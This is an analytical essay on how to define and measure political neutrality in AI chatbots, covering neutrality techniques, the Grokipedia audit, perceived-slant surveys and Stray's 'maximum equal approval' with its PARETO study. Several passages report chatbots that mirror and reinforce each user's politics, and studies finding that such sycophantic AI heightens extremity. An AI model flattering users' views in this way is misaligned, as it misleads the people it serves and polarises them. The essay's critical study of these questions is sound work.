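All of these rules assume that one good standard can govern every answer. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible and instead offer developers eight approximations to choose from. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems on the market.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | The user gets no help |
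| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | It can confuse users, and stating the current school budget may sound like approval of it |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, disputes over what is reasonable, false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the answer as biased | Readers may be influenced despite the label |
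| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Generic answers that ignore what a user needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's lean and its likely causes | The lean remains |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leans | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe systems |

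Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. No technique meets all five criteria, but uniform neutrality comes closest, missing only user control. It requires consistency, so if a model's answer about Donald Trump is positive, its answer about Barack Obama should be about as positive. Insulting answers about both would also be consistent, so the researchers accept that each answer could still be biased.

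Fisher and colleagues rate three of their eight techniques as failing on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. The three are the two kinds of transparency and matching users' politics. The paper defines neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, so it is odd to call these three approximations of it. Transparency is better understood as a remedy for a system that is not neutral. A reader who knows that a chatbot leans left can allow for it, as a reader of a socialist newspaper does. The federal executive order relies on the same idea when it accepts disclosure. To make disclosure useful, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings on separate scales, such as economic and social policy, with different labels for different countries.

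A developer could also choose a technique for each question. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree in which the model answers factual questions directly, refuses harmful ones and gives several views on matters of opinion. Forum AI's flowchart uses a similar idea for grading answers. Fisher also co-wrote the Forum AI paper.

### Mirroring the user's politics

The name "reflective neutrality" comes from therapists, who often repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. In the AI version, a company would adapt the model to each user's outlook, so that a socialist, for example, would get socialist answers. It would do this either with stored instructions or by retraining a small part of the model for each user.

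A chatbot that agrees with every user is neutral towards them in one respect, and the company doesn't have to impose its own outlook. But unlike a therapist who repeats a patient's thought, the chatbot adds arguments for it. If it tells a supporter of a $17 minimum wage why $17 is right, and tells an opponent why it is wrong, it takes a side in both conversations. If 60 users support a rise and 40 oppose it, the chatbot will argue for the rise 60 times and against it 40 times. This may not change the result of a referendum, but it will probably leave both groups surer of themselves and less able to understand each other.

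Under OpenAI's rules, something very close to this is a fault called "user escalation", in which a reply adopts and strengthens the user's political stance. The same change could therefore make a chatbot more neutral by one published definition and more biased by another.

Mirroring is also dangerous on factual questions, because the effects of vaccines do not depend on a user's politics. It is easier to defend when restricted to values the user has stated. If a user explains how she weighs future generations against present costs, the chatbot can reason from her values to a recommendation on a carbon tax. It could do the same for a user with the opposite values, using the same facts. If the chatbot had to guess a user's values from her age or interest in hunting, it would often guess wrong, and she might never find out that it had guessed.

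### Variety among models

A free press can be balanced as a whole even when most newspapers are partisan. Fisher and colleagues apply this idea to AI, citing Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's defense of the competition of ideas in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). If some chatbots leaned left and others right, users could choose one or compare several. Companies would then not have to be neutral, nor would officials have to define neutrality.

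Fisher and colleagues' formula for the condition requires the variance of the models' answers, a measure of how far apart they are, to exceed some threshold. High variance does not mean that the answers are balanced. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), four chatbots at −10, −9, −1 and 0 would have a variance of 20.5, although none is right of centre. Four at −3, −1, 1 and 3 would have a variance of only 5. With a threshold of 10, the lopsided market would pass and the balanced one would fail. A better formula would also require roughly equal numbers on each side, and would count users as well as products, because a conservative chatbot that nobody uses does little to balance a liberal one with hundreds of millions of users.

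Chatbots marketed as politically different may not give different answers either. Gab markets Arya as a conservative chatbot, but half of its answers in the Washington Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Fisher and colleagues themselves describe most current models as liberal. Even real variety helps only people who know which way each system leans and are willing to read something they disagree with.

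### How a written definition becomes a score

xAI has tried to add some variety to encyclopedias. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, which its model Grok writes, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Whether it succeeded depends on how one measures neutrality, and an audit by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, shows the steps by which a form of words turns into a number.

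The researchers used an eight-part definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article presents significant views fairly and in proportion, takes no side, uses factual rather than persuasive language, separates facts from opinions, doesn't exaggerate fringe views, doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts, avoids judgmental words and keeps an impartial tone. They gave this definition to Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek and had each model rate both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians, which produced about 11,000 ratings. The scale ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

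| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four judges found Grokipedia less neutral, including Grok, which had written it. That agreement is the audit's strongest result. The percentages mean much less because they depend heavily on the judge. Claude rated 85% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and DeepSeek rated 16%, though both had the same definition and read the same articles. Alpha, which measures agreement among the four judges, was 0.40, far below Forum AI's minimum.

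To find out who benefited, the researchers used political scientists' ratings of each politician's party on nine scales. On Grokipedia, politicians from economically right-wing parties received more favourable articles, by about 0.22 of a point for each standard deviation to the right. Those from parties that support gay rights received less favourable ones, by about 0.10. On Wikipedia, politicians from parties that support gay rights received more favourable articles, by 0.08, and there was no reliable economic lean. Ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's.

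An article can be favourable because the writer is biased or because the politician did well. The judges saw only the article, so they could assess its tone and apparent balance but could not compare it with the politician's record. Grokipedia's articles were also more favourable to politicians whose parties respect free elections and democratic norms, by about 0.12 of a point. The audit counts that as an ideological lean, but an accurate encyclopedia would describe ministers from the other parties less favourably if they were more likely to have jailed opponents or rigged votes. The same doubt applies, with less force, to the economic result. The audit assumes that politicians of every ideology deserve equally favourable articles on average, much as Anthropic's test assumes that both requests in a pair deserve equally good answers.

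Vlahos and colleagues worried that a definition of neutrality borrowed from Wikipedia would favour Wikipedia, so they deleted it from the instructions and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. The judges gave exactly the same rating 86% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the definition had not distorted the results. But the definition seems to have had little influence of any kind, and the judges apparently applied their own standard of neutrality with or without it. That standard may well have come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text, in which case deleting the definition would not have removed Wikipedia's standard from the test.

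An audit with a written definition has an advantage over one that gives only a verdict, because it is easier to criticise. The definition does not settle how strict a judge should be, and Vlahos and colleagues have not yet compared their ratings with human readers' ratings. All four models rated Grokipedia as the more slanted encyclopedia, but nobody has checked whether conservative and liberal readers would both agree.

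## Neutrality defined by the judgment of opposing groups

Written rules leave a grader to decide which views are legitimate and how much warmth is too much. A developer can avoid some of those decisions by showing an answer to people on opposing sides of the issue and asking what they think of it. Researchers have done this on a large scale, some by asking readers which party an answer favours and others by asking whether they approve of it.

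### Perceived slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, without revealing which model had written them. Participants compared answers head to head and judged which party the answers favoured. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 assessments, or 18 per person. A model's perceived slant is the average of these judgments.

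*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. The Democrats' judgment is more convincing evidence of a slant, since Republicans may call an answer left-leaning simply because they disagree with it, a motive Democrats don't have.

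One of Alibaba's models, for example, answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence, and readers placed it on the left.

The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. Readers found the new answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided. The neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better arguments and how much from this vocabulary. A model might earn a better score by keeping a one-sided argument and adding a sentence that calls the issue complex.

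Hall warned that readers may see a correct statement as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think this distorted their results, because their topics were mostly about values and because people in both parties saw a slant. That defence is fair, but it would not help a developer who used the same test on answers about vaccines. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

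A low slant score also doesn't mean that anyone likes the answer. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can have no slant and still please nobody.

### Maximum equal approval

In a February 2025 post for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jonathan Stray proposed a definition of neutrality that excludes empty answers. When a user asks about a controversy, the chatbot should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray called this *maximum equal approval* and modelled it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors should write articles that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as accurate accounts of their views.

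Stray and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that an answer receives from the two sides. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Then

**Maximum equal approval = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|**

Requiring equal scores is not enough, because an answer that scores 0.2 with both sides meets that requirement. The frontier excludes such an answer if both sides rate another answer higher.

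The averages from the researchers' study show how the two parts of the definition work together. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with 0.5 meaning neither. The last column applies the definition of the frontier to the averages, although the researchers applied it to each issue separately.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier? |
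|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | Yes |
| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |

GPT's default answers are on the frontier because at least one side liked each alternative less, but the gap between the sides is 0.12. Grok's default answers have a gap of only 0.01 but are off the frontier because both sides liked the two-sided answers better. The two-sided answers have the smallest gap of those on the frontier.

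In theory, every question should have an answer on the frontier that both sides approve of equally. Small changes of wording shift approval slightly, so a writer who starts from an answer that one side prefers and edits it towards the other should eventually reach equal approval. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and have to choose the one closest to equal approval. They can also measure closeness in other ways, such as by the ratio of the two scores or by the lower score. Stray and colleagues tried both and got nearly the same results.

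Taking the lower of two groups' scores has also been used in peacebuilding. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) describes a project that ranked statements by the rate of agreement in whichever group agreed least, a method called max-min agreement. The method is meant to find statements that people in conflict can all endorse. Maximum equal approval is a weaker requirement, because an opponent of abortion can approve of an answer that explains the case for abortion well without agreeing with it.

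Stray and colleagues take their main reason for this definition from conflict mediation. A mediator stays neutral so that both parties will keep trusting the process, and in their view a chatbot should be neutral so that people who disagree can use the same source of information. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate one for each camp. They claim that some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but not that all should be.

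They also appeal to fairness. Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion dispute they would be on would have reason to want a chatbot that served both sides equally well. The Center for Human-Compatible AI post adds that the equality is between people, not their ideas, so a chatbot can treat two camps alike without assuming that their arguments are equally good.

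Strict equality can lower one side's score a lot while barely raising the other's. Suppose one answer scores 0.95 with the first side and 0.69 with the second, and another scores 0.70 with both. Both answers are on the frontier, and the rule picks the equal one, which lowers the first side's score by 0.25 and raises the second side's by 0.01. A mediator might accept that trade-off to avoid any appearance of favouritism, but many users would find it perverse.

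### What opposing sides approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues on which American opinion is divided. For each issue, they took ten prompts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones, from Reddit posts. With eight answers to each prompt, the dataset has 1,600 answers. The 7,434 participants each read four answers on different issues and rated each answer on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings.

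The two-sided answers did best. They were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12, or 60%. No other kind of answer came closest on more than 15% of the issues. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech reached 0.70.

A balanced chatbot might still lose customers to one that agrees with them. The researchers estimated this risk by comparing the two-sided answers with answers that argued only for the reader's side. On average, the two-sided answers lowered approval from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, less than 10% each. Approval fell much more on a few issues, with drops of 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers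 attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

The strongest evidence in favour of two-sided answers is that people who disagreed about abortion, guns and deportation rated the same short texts nearly equally. Giving each side an equal paragraph did not guarantee this result, since one side might have distrusted AI more or found its own arguments badly chosen. The format still has faults when a dispute has more than two positions or the evidence is lopsided.

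The averages are more reliable than the results for single issues. Each kind of answer had about 186 readers per issue, roughly 93 on each side. If individual scores typically differ from their average by about 0.3, chance would move the gap on one issue by about 0.04, enough to change which answer comes closest to equality. Over 20 issues, the error in the average gap shrinks to about 0.01.

The study also tested only one kind of balance, the two-paragraph answer. The researchers did not compare it with answers designed to describe four positions or to separate facts from values, so the results don't show that two paragraphs are better than those. Nobody had asked the models that gave the default answers to be balanced, so a simple instruction might close much of the gap. All the participants were Americans reading other people's questions in a survey. Approval was lower when the prompt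 was politically charged, so people who type their own angry questions may be harder to please.

Participants also explained their ratings in writing. One praised a two-sided answer on taxing the wealthy because it "did not favor either viewpoint". Another wrote that, before reading Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, they had not considered that an increase could hurt people. But some participants wanted a verdict. One was glad that Grok answered a question about gun control without trying to "sugar-coat it".

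The researchers used a language model to count the reasons people gave. These are the shares among answers that the reader had rated highly:

| Reason for liking the answer | Default answers | Two-sided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 66% |
| Impartial even when disagreeing with the user | 19% | 40% |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 72% |
| Factually accurate | 24% | 13% |
| Takes a reasoned position | 20% | 9% |
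| Supports its claims with evidence | 10% | 3% |

Readers approved of the two-sided answers mainly because they were polite and balanced. They praised these answers for accuracy about half as often as they did the default answers, perhaps because two short paragraphs of argument leave little room for evidence. This suggests that people can approve of an answer without having thought much about whether it is true, but it doesn't mean that the two-sided answers were less accurate.

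Readers strongly disliked only 4% of the two-sided answers, compared with 7% of the default ones and 14% of the one-sided ones. Of those who disliked a two-sided answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided or unbalanced, even though it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. About 10% complained of false balance, or roughly 15 of the approximately 3,700 people who read a two-sided answer. One of them was the participant who denied that school vouchers have two sides and wrote of voucher supporters that "they are wrong". That reader was unusual, since vouchers were among the issues on which opposing sides agreed most about the answers.

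An unusual reader can still be right. For example, someone who made the same complaint about a balanced answer on whether vaccines cause autism would be correct, but the rule would still count the complaint as one low rating among many.

### When the true answer is unpopular

Suppose a true answer scores 0.9 with one side and 0.3 with the other, while a vague answer scores 0.6 with both. Both answers are on the frontier, since switching from either to the other would lower one side's score. The rule therefore picks the vague answer, and so do the versions of the rule based on ratios and on the lower of the two scores.

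Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* gives an example of such vagueness from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the question for each individual to decide. Google quickly corrected this. Hall studies perceived slant and thinks companies should measure it, but argues that a system should say so when the evidence is overwhelming.

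Stray and colleagues reply that their definition is for disputes about values. They asked people about taxing carbon, not about whether the climate is changing. This restriction is sensible, but someone has to classify a question with one of the tests for open questions before applying the rule. An answer about a carbon tax also contains factual claims, and readers approve or disapprove of the answer as a whole. If opponents of the tax would score an answer higher for leaving out the damage from warming, the rule gives a reason to leave it out.

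The researchers add that most real controversies involve values, including values about which sources deserve trust. Many disputes do involve values, which is why facts alone rarely end them. But this doesn't mean that people's approval should influence the factual part of an answer.

They also reply that the rule should encourage accuracy, because people object when the other side's arguments are misleading. The example above has only two answers, but a developer can write others. Suppose an accurate answer that takes the sceptics' doubts seriously scores 0.85 and 0.62. Both sides prefer it to the vague answer, which is no longer on the frontier, so the rule picks the accurate one. If the sceptics had given it only 0.55, the vague answer would have won again. Whether the rule rewards accuracy therefore depends on how far a good explanation can win over people who dislike its conclusion.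 Stray and colleagues leave that question to future research.

The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Contributors write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other contributors rate the notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) recounts that X originally used majority rule but replaced it with a "bridging algorithm". The algorithm uses past ratings to place contributors and notes along the main line of disagreement, then estimates how much support a note has apart from its appeal to one side. X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

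Partisan raters seem to help such a system by catching the other side's errors. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, which Stray and colleagues cite, combined a survey with data from Community Notes. People flagged false posts most often when the posts favoured the other side. The most politically motivated users were more biased, but they flagged more posts and were at least as good as others at telling false posts from true ones.

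*Community Notes* (2025) reviews research which found that published notes also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But it also cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not win enough agreement to be published. More polarizing posts also appear less likely to receive a published note.

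Requiring agreement between camps therefore seems to exclude falsehoods more reliably than it admits disputed truths. That may be tolerable on X, where a note that fails to win agreement leaves the post as it was. But a chatbot has to reply with something, and if the accurate answer fails, it will probably give a less committal one.

In the Center for Human-Compatible AI post, Stray uses the shape of the earth as an example of a factual dispute. Stray accepts that hedging such a well-supported fact for everyone would be tiresome, but suggests that a chatbot should include the best arguments for a flat earth when the user believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will prove more convincing. Engaging with a user's reasons is respectful and probably persuades better than ignoring them. But to win equal approval from people who believe the earth is flat, an answer would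 also have to avoid telling them plainly that they are mistaken.

### Who counts as a side

The way people are sorted into groups can change the result of comparing the groups' approval. PARETO sorted people by their answers to one survey question per issue. On the minimum wage, it separated supporters of a $15 federal minimum from opponents.

Suppose that 40 people oppose the rise, of whom 30 want to keep the present minimum wage and 10 want no minimum at all. An answer with an approval score of 0.8 among the 30 and 0.2 among the 10 averages 0.65 among opponents. If supporters of the rise also give it 0.65, the two sides approve of it equally. But if the 10 are counted as a separate group, the gap between the highest and lowest group scores is 0.6.

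An average can also hide strong disapproval within a group. If everyone on one side agrees with "I approve of this AI response", that side scores 0.75. The other side gets the same score if three-quarters of its members strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree.

Researchers could identify the sides from the data, as the Community Notes algorithm does. They would not need to choose a survey question, but they would still have to decide how many groups to look for, which also affects Overton coverage. The Center for Human-Compatible AI post estimates that considering as few as three to five groups may be practical. It also warns that an opponent could corrupt a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is.

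Once a group counts as a side, its size no longer matters. Suppose 90 people are on one side and 10 on the other. One answer scores 0.6 with both sides, and another scores 0.9 with the 90 and 0.5 with the 10. The second answer averages 0.86 across all 100 people, but the rule picks the first. Each member of the small group has nine times as much influence on the choice as a member of the large one.

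Stray and colleagues welcome this equal weighting because small groups are often the less powerful ones, though they also mention that a developer could weight approval by the size of each side. Equal weight is attractive when the 10 people are members of a religious minority facing a restriction on their worship. It is harder to defend when they belong to a tiny movement that wants to take away other people's rights. The developer's only protection against such a movement is to refuse to count it as a side, which reduces its influence from half to nothing. A small change that moves a group over the threshold for being a side therefore takes it from no say to as much as the majority.

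Critics of formal equality worry, conversely, that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away from a shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that it might sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight. Weighting both sides equally is a reasonable default for a chatbot that has to handle thousands of disputes nobody has studied in advance, but it doesn't help a developer recognise the exceptions.

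The rule also assumes that both sides rate in the same way. If conservatives gave every AI answer 0.1 less than they thought it deserved, an answer that served both sides equally well would appear to favour liberals by 0.1. To close that gap, the developer would have to tilt the answer towards conservatives. PARETO found no sign of general distrust this large, since the two-sided answers scored almost the same with both groups. But its participants had nothing to gain by marking answers down. If a company announced that ratings would shape its chatbot's answers, activists on each side would have a reason to mark down every answer.

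### Approval, trust and neutrality

The two versions of maximum equal approval use different questions. In 2025, Stray wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, and stressed that this differs from asking whether it is the text they wanted. The 2026 study based its main results on the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the question Stray had wanted to avoid.

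Stray and colleagues support the change with evidence from further survey questions, which asked whether each answer was fair, included the reader's view, summarised the issue well or was biased against the reader. The replies were correlated, as they are in studies of trust in news, so the researchers concluded that people form one overall judgment and express it in whatever words a survey offers. Approval was also correlated with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again.

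When readers moved from an answer that argued only for their own side to a two-sided one, their agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average. They found an answer that left out their opponents' views at least as fair as one that included them, so one side's opinion that an answer is fair is weak evidence that it is.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw chatbots that agreed with them about politics as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that the two kinds were equally biased in opposite directions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of people who had used a flattering chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as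 did 8% of those who had used a less flattering one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Maximum equal approval guards well against this kind of error because people on both sides must rate the same answer. Conservatives can notice a liberal slant that liberals miss. This protection disappears if the chatbot adapts its answers to each user. Judging by the averages in PARETO, a chatbot that gave all users their own side's case would score about 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, higher than the two-sided answers scored with either group. A company that measured approval only among its own users could easily mistake this for neutrality. To detect the slant, it would have to show liberals the answers written for conservatives, and vice versa.

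Asking both sides to judge the same text still can't reveal an error that suits them both. Suppose two parties each propose a budget that would greatly increase the national debt. Supporters of each party might prefer an answer that compares the spending plans and says little about the debt. Both groups would rate that answer equally highly, and only people outside them would object to how little it said about the debt.

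*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that designers should measure the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction, since a useful chatbot must sometimes challenge its users. But someone would have to define good deliberation, and people who distrust that person's politics would object, as they do to Forum AI's rules and Anthropic's. Approval ratings avoid this problem. A developer could use both measures, treating a low rating from one side as a reason to examine an answer rather than as proof of bias.

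A system that all sides trust can still affect politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. People who used an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they also became more likely to say they would vote, and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. Changes like these could well help one party more than another in a close election.

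Stray would not count that against the guide. The Center for Human-Compatible AI post argues that a chatbot trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or even lie, because true information sometimes persuades. On this view, a chatbot may change people's minds if they change them for good reasons and if those on both sides would accept that it had presented the reasons fairly.
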